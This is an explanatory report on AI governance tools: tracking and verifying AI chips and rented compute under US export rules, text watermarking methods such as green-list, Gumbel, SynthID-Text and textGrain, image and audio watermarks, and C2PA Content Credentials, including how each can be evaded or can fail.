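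Officials would also have to investigate chips that stop responding, which may be broken, unplugged or smuggled. If 2% of 100,000 chips missed their monthly check, inspectors would have 2,000 to explain. A growing backlog of unexplained chips would be the clearest sign that the system was failing.

### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose them. The department could choose the method. Besides pings, the options include inspections and statements by companies about where their chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

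A company's own statement would add little, since smugglers already lie on export forms. The bill's wording on inspections is also weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it refers to "periodic" audits, which do not have to be random or unannounced. An owner with notice of an audit could move or relabel machines, as the smugglers in Allen's testimony did.

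The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

Nvidia has also objected to anything resembling a backdoor or a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. This answers the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's computers, but some security risk remains because any new software on a chip can contain mistakes.

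In December 2026 the measure became part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text, which followed on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips, ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and instruct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on the bill on that date.

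### Checking who rents computing

A company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent access to them. Until recently, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use such chips located in other countries over the internet, if neither the customer nor the purpose was on a prohibited list.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for rented computing. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who rented enough computing to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Romney's bill would have extended the checks to chip sellers, who would have recorded each foreign customer's name, internet address and real owners, and where the customer would use the product.

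The Trump administration eventually chose licences. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The test includes where the ultimate parent company is based, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them, which gives the government a small part of a chip register.

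Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get their licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The first useful evidence about the rule will therefore come in 2027.

The obvious way to evade such a rule is to use a shell company. A data centre may find a respectable owner on paper and miss the person who is really paying. Banks have the same problem with money laundering, and they deal with it partly by watching for unusual behaviour. Cloud companies could do the same, for example by questioning a furniture importer that rents 3,000 chips for three months, whoever owns it.

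A customer could also divide its work among five providers, so that none of them saw a large run. To detect this, the providers would have to report big rentals to one office that could add them up. The office could test the system by sending providers fake customers with false papers and publishing the share that were caught.

Such checks can invade privacy, because companies put medical records and trade secrets on rented machines. But a provider already knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, since it bills them for that use. It could report only the identity and chip-hours of customers who exceed a high threshold, without opening any files. A run of 10^25 operations uses 7 million chip-hours, far more than a hospital or a small business would rent. If the office received thousands of reports a month, the threshold would be too low.

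These measures apply only to foreign customers, which is the bigger gap for safety. An American start-up could rent 32,000 chips in Virginia and train a frontier model without any provider having to tell the government.

### Finding out what a chip is computing

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore that might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. This is a fair criticism of treating location as a measure of danger, but a weaker objection to the Chip Security Act, which is meant to find chips in places where they should not be.

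Location checks are fundamentally limited as a tool for safety oversight, because the best-equipped developers have their chips legally, in known buildings in the United States. Even perfect checks would have shown nothing unusual during the Hugging Face attack.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the work itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The method has four steps:

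1. Each chip occasionally takes a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory and stores it in a log that the owner can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs.
4. The developer shows which run produced each fingerprint, and the inspectors repeat short stretches of that run to confirm it.

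The inspectors need only a small sample. Suppose that a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 3,200 of them for an undeclared run. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, the probability that they miss all the secret ones is about:

(1 − 0.032)^100 ≈ 0.04

They therefore have a 96% chance of finding at least one chip from the run, as long as every chip in the run has logged something. The strongest safety argument for a chip register is that they also need a complete list of the company's chips, because they would never sample unregistered chips in a hidden building.

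Nobody has put this into practice at scale. The chips would need tamper-proof logs. Repeating a calculation on thousands of chips also doesn't always give identical results, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences without leaving room for cheating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggested adding a secure processor that could check a chip's activity and enforce agreed rules. This processor would give a regulator much more control, but officials could not use the Chip Security Act to demand it because of the act's clause on hindering a chip's functions.

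A cheaper method is to look at patterns of use. Large-scale training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step for weeks, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of users. A cloud company can see the difference without reading the data. The difference is less clear with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks like answering customers. Inspectors can use these patterns to decide where to look, but the patterns are weak evidence of what the chips are being used for.

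### Smaller sites, older chips and Chinese chips

A developer could divide a training run among ten buildings of 3,200 chips each. The main obstacle is communication. For a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 800 gigabytes. If the sites exchange updates after every ten-second step, each needs a connection of about 640 gigabits per second. If they exchange updates only once every 500 steps, each needs about 1.3 gigabits per second. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) describes a method of this kind, though it can be harder to get the same quality from a very large model this way.

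A threshold for each building, like the one in Romney's bill, would miss all ten sites. A register that added up chips by owner would detect them, unless the developer had also set up ten shell companies. In that case, regular traffic between supposedly unrelated firms would be a useful clue.

A new register would start with a large gap, because many older chips, such as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, changed hands before anyone proposed to track them. Regulators could ask owners to declare their existing stock, and could make repairs and software updates depend on it. Some owners would still not declare their chips, but the chips wear out and lose value every year. A large training run on them would also be easier to see from outside. The A100 does roughly a third as much useful work as the chip in the calculation above, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 100,000 of them for 90 days,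 and would need more space and electricity.

Chips made outside the countries that control exports are the hardest to track. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei may have had more than that, since front companies allegedly obtained over two million chips for it, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An American register could not track these chips, and Chinese developers have more reason to buy them each time export controls tighten.

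Export enforcement can still slow China down while its factories are behind. Safety oversight would need the Chinese government's consent, because only that government could let inspectors count Huawei's chips or read their logs. Without that consent, other countries would have to rely on satellite images, power use and intelligence, which might reveal a site of 32,000 chips but would probably miss one of 3,200.

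## Watermarking text

Unlike registration and tracking, which cover developers and their machines, watermarking covers what the models produce. Text is the hardest kind of content to mark. A program can slightly brighten some of a picture's millions of pixels without anyone noticing, but a sentence has only a few dozen characters, and readers notice almost any change to them. A developer could insert invisible characters, but anyone could remove them with a simple program. The main methods therefore hide the signal in the choice of words.

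### Where the signal goes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "damp" 20%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "grey" if the number is below 0.5, "overcast" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "damp" if it is higher.

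When several words would fit equally well, the developer can let a secret key influence which one the model picks. A single word can't show that a text is watermarked, but over hundreds of words the choices match the key far more often than they would by chance. A detector needs only the text and the key, not the model, so checking a passage is fast and takes little computing power.

Because the key affects only the draw, a developer can add a watermark without retraining the model. For the same reason, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

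### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that favours part of the vocabulary at each step:

1. The software scrambles the previous token with the key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ (gamma).
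3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the score of every green token and recalculates the probabilities.
4. It draws the next token in the usual way.

The division changes with the previous token, so a word that is green after "cold" may be red after "warm". *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some later versions use one fixed list instead. A fixed list is simpler, but someone could work it out by counting which words the model overuses.

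With a bonus of 2, a green token's weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. The bonus has much less effect when the model is almost certain of the next word. If "Obama" has a 99.9% chance of following "Barack" but is red, its chance is still at least 99.3%. A stricter version of the method bans red tokens, which would make it impossible to write "Barack Obama" whenever "Obama" was red.

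The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If a passage has T tokens and G of them are green, its score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance variation. Take a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. Unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens. If the detector finds 90:

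z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5

Unmarked text would reach this score by chance less than once in a billion passages. The calculation assumes that each token is independent of the others, which is wrong if a writer repeats a phrase that happens to be green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

They tested the method on 200-token passages in the style of news articles, using a small model, a green list of half the vocabulary and a bonus of 2. They detected 98.4% of the watermarked passages at a threshold of z = 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked passages should exceed. In most of the passages they missed, the model had reproduced memorised text.

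### The Gumbel method

The green-list method raises the probabilities the model gives to some words. In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid this. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes his idea, which was to keep the model's probabilities but replace the random draw of each word with one that looks random to anyone without the key.

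The software combines the key with the last few tokens to give each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the candidate with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that candidate.

| Candidate | Probability p | Keyed number r | Score r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.90 | **0.70** |
| damp | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

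"Overcast" wins here, but a different preceding phrase would produce different numbers. The exponent handicaps unlikely words by exactly the right amount. A candidate's score falls below x with probability x^p, and all its rivals' scores fall below x with probability x^(1 − p). Its chance of winning is therefore:

∫₀¹ p·x^(p − 1) · x^(1 − p) dx = p

So "grey" still wins half the time, averaged over all possible keys.

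The detector recalculates r for each token in the passage. In unmarked text the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in marked text they tend to be close to 1. A standard test adds up −ln(1 − r) for all the tokens. The average for unmarked text is 1 per token. In marked text it is still 1 for a token that was certain to be chosen, but 1.5 for one with a probability of one half and 2.08 for one with a probability of a quarter. A marked passage of 200 choices between two equally likely words will total about 300, compared with 200 for unmarked text. That difference is about seven times the typical chance variation.

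The method can make answers less varied, which the average does not show. The key and the preceding tokens together determine the next token, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may get the same answer both times. This is a nuisance for someone who wants ten different ideas for a title.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind described its own method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in October 2024. It chooses each token by a knockout tournament:

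1. The software draws a large number of candidates from the model's probabilities. The same word can appear many times, and likely words usually do.
2. The key and the last few tokens assign every word a 0 or a 1 for each round.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and the software settles ties at random.
4. The winners go through to the next round, which uses new values, until only one candidate remains.

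Google's standard setting has 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates for every token. The software avoids this by calculating how each round would change the probabilities. If a word's value is g, and S is the total probability of all the words with a 1, then:

new probability = old probability × (1 + g − S)

Two rounds might change the earlier example as follows:

| | grey | overcast | damp |
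|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Values in round one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After round one | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Values in round two | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After round two | 13.75% | 69.75% | 16.5% |

With this key, "overcast" is now clearly the most likely word. But each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so g and S both average one half and the multiplier averages 1. Averaged over many keys, the model's original probabilities are unchanged, as in the Gumbel method. The detector looks up the values of the words in a passage and checks whether more of them are 1s than the half expected by chance.

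To test whether watermarking affects quality, Google compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. Across about 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

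With that many responses, a general drop in quality would probably have shown up in the ratings. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a crude measure, and most people judge one answer at a time, so the ratings could miss a lack of variety across answers. A user who asked for ten stories and got ten similar ones might well have liked the first.

### Undetectable watermarks

Repetition can also reveal a watermark. Someone who sends one prompt a hundred times and always gets the same opening can tell that the words aren't being drawn at random. In 2023 the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a scheme to prevent this. Their standard requires that a tester without the key do no better than guessing whether the model is watermarking its output, even if they can send as many prompts as they like and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers.

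The scheme leaves the start of each response unmarked and chooses its tokens using truly random draws. The software keeps a running total, in bits, of how surprising the choices have been. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of a quarter adds two. Once the total is high enough, the opening is so unlikely that the model will almost certainly never write it again. The software then combines the opening with the key to produce the numbers for all the later draws. Since the opening is new each time, the numbers are too. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries each possible place and tests the text that follows.

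The proof assumes that the key stays secret, that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power, and that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and most modern encryption also assumes they exist. If these assumptions hold, the watermark cannot reduce quality in any way that a practical test could measure, which is a much stronger guarantee than a user survey can give.

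The proof doesn't guarantee that the mark will survive editing. The scheme also needs fairly long texts. If marking began only after 128 bits and each token added half a bit on average, the first 256 tokens would have no mark, and many chatbot answers are shorter than that.

### Text with few choices

All of these methods require more than one acceptable next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so no key can influence it without introducing a mistake. Computer code often leaves just as little choice. Anthropic says that Claude's code generally carries less of a watermark than its prose, though the comments that explain the code leave some freedom. This is a sizeable gap in coverage, since programming is one of the main uses of these models.

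Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked out how much a lack of choice weakens the green-list signal. They measure how evenly the probability is spread among the possible tokens with a quantity called spike entropy:

S = Σ p / (1 + cp)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and c depends on the green share of the vocabulary and the size of the bonus. With half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, c is about 0.76. S then ranges from 0.57, when only one token is possible, to nearly 1, when a great many tokens are equally likely. The expected number of green tokens is at least 0.88 × T × S, where S is now the average over the passage.

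If the model has no choice in any of 200 tokens, the formula gives 100 green tokens, the number expected by chance. The news passages in the experiment had an average S of 0.807, for which the formula gives at least 142 green tokens. The actual average was 159.5.

Longer text can make up for a weak signal, but it has to be much longer. The table compares two kinds of text, again using a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary. Green tokens make up 45% of the freer text, such as an essay, and 30% of the more constrained text, such as a list of facts.

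| Tokens | z for the freer text | z for the constrained text |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,200 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

Doubling the length multiplies z by only about 1.4. The freer text needs 75 tokens to reach a z of 4, and the constrained text needs 1,200. A one-line answer to a factual question will therefore almost never carry a usable watermark, whichever method the developer chooses.

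Claude also chooses few words when it only corrects the grammar of someone else's essay, so the watermark may be undetectable. If Claude translates the essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though all the ideas came from a person. The watermark is evidence of who chose the words, but a teacher or an editor may want to know who came up with the ideas.

### Newer methods and results

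By 2026 researchers were paying more attention to variety. OpenAI released a method called textGrain on 5 October. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview with textGrain's lead author, Li Xiang, explains the idea with a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, and the model can write either word with any one key.

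TextGrain measures, in bits, how much randomness the key uses up. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of randomness and a 70–30 choice has 0.88, so a watermark that turns the first into the second uses up 0.12 bits. The Gumbel method would use up the whole bit. A developer can set a limit on this loss, accepting a weaker signal in return for more varied answers.

OpenAI tested textGrain on psychology texts at a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that the detector wrongly flags one in a hundred unmarked passages. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". OpenAI also reported that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text,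 but gave no comparison figures.

These results look worse than the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues achieved with 200 tokens and a far stricter threshold. The methods and texts differ, but the models are probably part of the reason. A small model from 2022 often gives many possible next words a similar probability, so a watermark can easily influence which one is chosen. A modern model trained to give good answers usually puts more of the probability on a few words, which leaves less room for a watermark. If this is part of the reason, watermarks will get harder to detect as models improve.

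Other developers have tried to restore variety by using more than one key. *TextSeal* describes a version of the Gumbel method with two keys. Its detector gives more weight to tokens for which the model had more than one plausible option, and it can find a watermarked passage inside a longer document. The method also leaves traces in other models trained on the watermarked text, which could help a company show that a rival had distilled its model.

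*Keyrings and TextOrca*, which the French AI company Mistral published on 2 December 2026, describes a watermark that uses several hidden sets of keys. Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and says the marked texts are almost as varied as unmarked ones. The false positive rate is a tenth of the one OpenAI used, but a fair comparison would need the same model, texts and lengths.

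People can also watermark text that no AI wrote. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, studied how well a language model could add a watermark by rewriting an existing document. A publisher might do this to find out later whether someone had trained a model on its articles.

### Marks that carry a message

The watermarks described so far show only whether a particular key influenced the text. A multi-bit watermark carries a longer message, such as the model's version or the month. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study published by the European Commission, the independent expert Puccetti (2026) notes that such techniques go beyond what the AI Act requires but could help improve simpler marks.

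One way to embed a message is to divide the vocabulary into four colours instead of two. At each token, the software uses the key to select one digit of the message, then favours the colour that matches the digit's value. With four colours, each digit carries two bits, so eight digits make a 16-bit message with 65,536 possible values.

Encoding a message in the watermark leaves much less signal for each digit. Suppose a 400-token passage carries eight digits and 45% of its tokens have the favoured colour. As a simple yes-or-no mark, it would score 9.2, which leaves no real doubt. But each digit has only 50 tokens, and another colour will sometimes be more common among them by chance. By a rough calculation, about one message in eight would contain a wrong digit. A developer could add spare digits to correct mistakes, but would then need a longer text.

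A watermark could also carry a message that identifies the user, which would help police trace a fraudster but could expose a whistleblower or a dissident. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about users or their chats. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark.

### Which companies mark text

Three of the largest providers now mark at least some of their models' text.

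| Provider | Method | Text that carries the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's app and website |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud partners |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, phased in from October 2026; API customers anywhere can opt in |

Google began watermarking text in 2024, before any law required it to, and presented the watermark, SynthID, as a way to help people identify AI-generated content. Google DeepMind (2024) cautioned that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". The company later released the software so that other developers could use it with their own keys.

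OpenAI held back for much longer. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* cites an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had argued internally about a text watermark for roughly two years, and that the watermark had been ready to release for about a year. OpenAI replied that it was still considering the watermark while it researched alternatives. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reported that the company worried that people could get round the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to polish a letter in their second language could face suspicion that a native speaker would not.

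A European legal duty to mark generated text took effect in August 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it as their reason for starting to watermark text. Anthropic applies its watermark everywhere because it has no durable way to limit it to one region, while OpenAI chose not to make its mark a global default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI's choice suggests that it, at least, would not yet be marking ChatGPT's text by default if the law didn't require it.

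Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control the random draw. One of these settings, temperature, determines how strongly the model prefers its likeliest words. When it is close to zero, the model almost always picks the likeliest word, so the draw is barely random.

Some users object to any interference with their text. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not sacrifice "an iota of clarity" to hide clues about where the text came from. Anthropic replies that the watermark only settles choices that a random number would have settled anyway, and that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. OpenAI tested its Astra model on standard benchmarks and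 found no meaningful loss. The Commission's study concluded that marking does not significantly lower quality. This is good evidence that watermarking preserves quality in ordinary use, but benchmarks with one right answer can't show whether a novelist gets less varied suggestions.

Most people still cannot check a text for a watermark themselves. Anthropic offers its detector to approved organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because it may miss marks or raise false alarms. Public access would also help anyone trying to remove a mark, since they could keep editing until the detector stopped finding it. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson, whose proposal led to several of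 these methods, was "gratified" that the European law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

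## Marking images, audio and video

Images have far more room for a watermark than text does, since even a small image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values. Image, audio and video files can also carry provenance metadata, which plain text cannot.

Metadata and watermarks make up for each other's main weaknesses. Metadata can hold a detailed history but is easily lost, while a watermark is more durable but carries only a short message. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI gives this as its reason for putting both on its images. The European Union's voluntary code of practice on marking, from June 2026, also calls for at least two methods in most cases, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

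The alternative to marking a file is to judge it by its appearance. The Japanese company Uravation offers a checker that does this and also reads metadata. Among images whose metadata recorded the use of generative AI, only 39.9% got a high score for looking AI-generated, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). Other tools may do better, but even a tool that judged appearance perfectly would not usually identify which company's system made a picture.

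### Training networks to hide and find a mark

Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark works differently in pictures than in text. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. The developer trains them together:

1. The encoder takes a picture and a message, and produces a slightly altered copy.
2. A program edits the copy at random, for example by cropping, compressing or rotating it.
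3. The decoder examines the result and tries to detect the mark and read the message. It also examines unmarked pictures.
4. An algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the visible change below a limit.

For detection alone, training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of:

loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

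Here x is the original picture and τ is a random edit. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The function d measures how different the marked copy looks, and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept.

Automatic measures of visible difference are unreliable, so Google's engineers also looked at original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted the mark to be subtle enough that they would be right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images are hardest to mark because they have little texture to hide a signal in. A developer may decide to leave such images unmarked, and a detector will then find no mark in them.

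### Message length, visibility and survival

As in text, a longer message leaves less signal for each bit. A simplified model shows what this costs in a picture:

reliability of one bit = (a ÷ s) × √(n ÷ b)

The encoder puts b bits into a picture with n colour values by changing each value by an amount a. The natural variation, s, hides the change.

Suppose a 512-by-512 picture carries 136 bits, the encoder changes each value by one level out of 255, and the natural variation is 20 levels. The reliability is 3.8, and the decoder misreads about one bit in 14,000. If someone crops away three-quarters of the picture, the reliability halves to 1.9 and the decoder misreads about four of the 136 bits, even when given the remaining part's original position. The developer could have prevented this by making the mark twice as strong, and so easier to see, or by cutting the message to 34 bits. Trained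 networks hide the signal more effectively, but the same tradeoff applies.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners, against several published systems. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of ordinary edit, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting for each. The table shows the share of marks that four of the systems detected, using thresholds that would wrongly flag an average of one in 1,000 unmarked pictures after the harshest edits.

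| System | Message | Random strengths | Harshest settings | Harshest spatial edits, such as rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| WAM | 32 bits | 90.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 bits | 88.8% | 76.8% | 51.7% |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 72.5% | 66.7% | 15.6% |

These systems differ in much more than message length, so the table can't show the effect of length alone. StegaStamp's marks survived added noise and losses of quality almost perfectly, but human raters noticed more flaws in its pictures than in those of any other system.

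SynthID-O's results are impressive, though Google was testing its own product. The pictures were also the size SynthID-O is designed for, while WAM and VideoSeal work at 256 by 256 pixels, which required resizing. The test used everyday edits, which are much easier for a watermark to survive than a deliberate attempt to remove it.

Edits damage the message more easily than the mark. After the harshest combinations of edits, SynthID-O detected 98% of marks but misread an average of about 14 of the 136 bits. A developer that needs the exact message therefore has to use some of the bits for error correction.

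### Marks made during generation

SynthID-Image adds its mark to a finished picture, while other methods build the mark into the generator. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. The steps often work on a compressed version of the picture, which a final network expands into pixels.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) puts the mark in the frequencies of the starting noise, as a pattern of rings. To detect it, the developer runs the generator backwards from the picture to estimate the original noise, then looks for the rings. The mark survives crops, flips and rotations well because it affects the whole composition. But running the generator backwards takes a lot of computing, and only someone who controls the generator can do it. The method also supports few distinguishable keys, according to *Hidden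 in the Noise* (2024), so it could not give each of a million users a different mark.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, briefly retrained the final network of an image generator so that every picture it produced contained a fixed series of bits, which a separate network could read. They were partly trying to protect watermarks in open-weight models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose watermarking step anyone could turn off by disabling one line of code. A mark built into the weights can't be turned off this way. The drawback is that every new message needs its own retrained network, which *METR* (2024), a watermarking paper unconnected with the evaluation group of that name, describes as infeasible for a service with millions of users.

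Google chose to mark pictures after generation so that one watermark would work for all its present and future models. A separate mark for each model would mean running many detectors on every picture, and Google expects detection to happen far more often than marking. But the encoder that adds the mark always changes the picture slightly, whereas some methods that mark pictures during generation provably don't lower quality. Those methods can, however, make a generator's pictures less varied. Google also has to keep recognising old marks after it improves the encoder, because pictures with those marks will stay in circulation.

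SynthID also marks the frames of a video and the waveform of a sound recording. A practical advantage of audio and video is that the encoder can mark the early parts while the generator is still producing the later ones. But the test results above are for still images, so they are weak evidence about whether an audio mark survives a bad phone line.

### What a Content Credential contains

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and OpenAI. C2PA calls its records Content Credentials. The news-technology body IPTC points out that the European code doesn't name a standard for signed metadata, but that only C2PA's fits the code's description.

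According to C2PA's explainer, a record has these main parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file, such as when a camera took the picture, what edits someone made and whether AI was involved.
- **A hash** is an exact fingerprint of the file's content, of the kind that could identify a leaked model. It ties the record to that version alone.
- **A digital signature** from the camera or program covers the assertions and the hash. Viewers check it against a public key.
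- **A certificate** states whose public key it is.

The certificate prevents a forger from passing off a new key as Leica's. Another organisation has signed the certificate, a third may have signed that organisation's certificate, and the chain should end at an authority on a published trust list. C2PA (2025) keeps a second list for services that confirm the time of signing. Certificates expire, so a viewer needs the confirmed time to check that the certificate was valid when the camera used it.

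### One photograph from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a phone that supports Content Credentials. The camera app records the time and the device, computes the hash and signs the record.

She then opens the picture in an editing program that also supports the standard. The program checks the camera's record and stores it, with the result of the check, as an "ingredient" of the new version. She brightens the picture and uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post. The program adds a second record that lists both edits and marks the removal as done by AI. It computes a new hash, because the pixels have changed, and signs the record with its own key. A newspaper's publishing system adds a third record in the same way.

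A reader's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the newest record, checks the signature and follows the certificates to the trust list. It can then display the picture's history. The file usually contains only the final picture, so the reader can't repeat the check on the original photograph and relies on the editing program's report that the camera's record was valid.

The chain can break at several points:

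- **Someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard.** If the program leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches, and the reader's software reports a problem. If it discards the record, the software finds nothing.
- **Someone converts the file or uploads it to a website that discards metadata.** The picture may look identical, but its history is gone.
- **Someone takes a screenshot.** This creates a new file with no record. A watermark in the pixels may survive.

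A later program can partly repair the first kind of break. If the photographer crops the picture with an old program and then opens it in one that supports the standard, the newer program can sign the picture in its current state, although the history won't record the crop.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since, but C2PA's explainer states that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is accurate. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph an AI-generated image of a flood on a screen, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. A signature from a familiar newspaper is useful because readers already have reasons to trust the newspaper, but one from an unknown company may be of little use to them.

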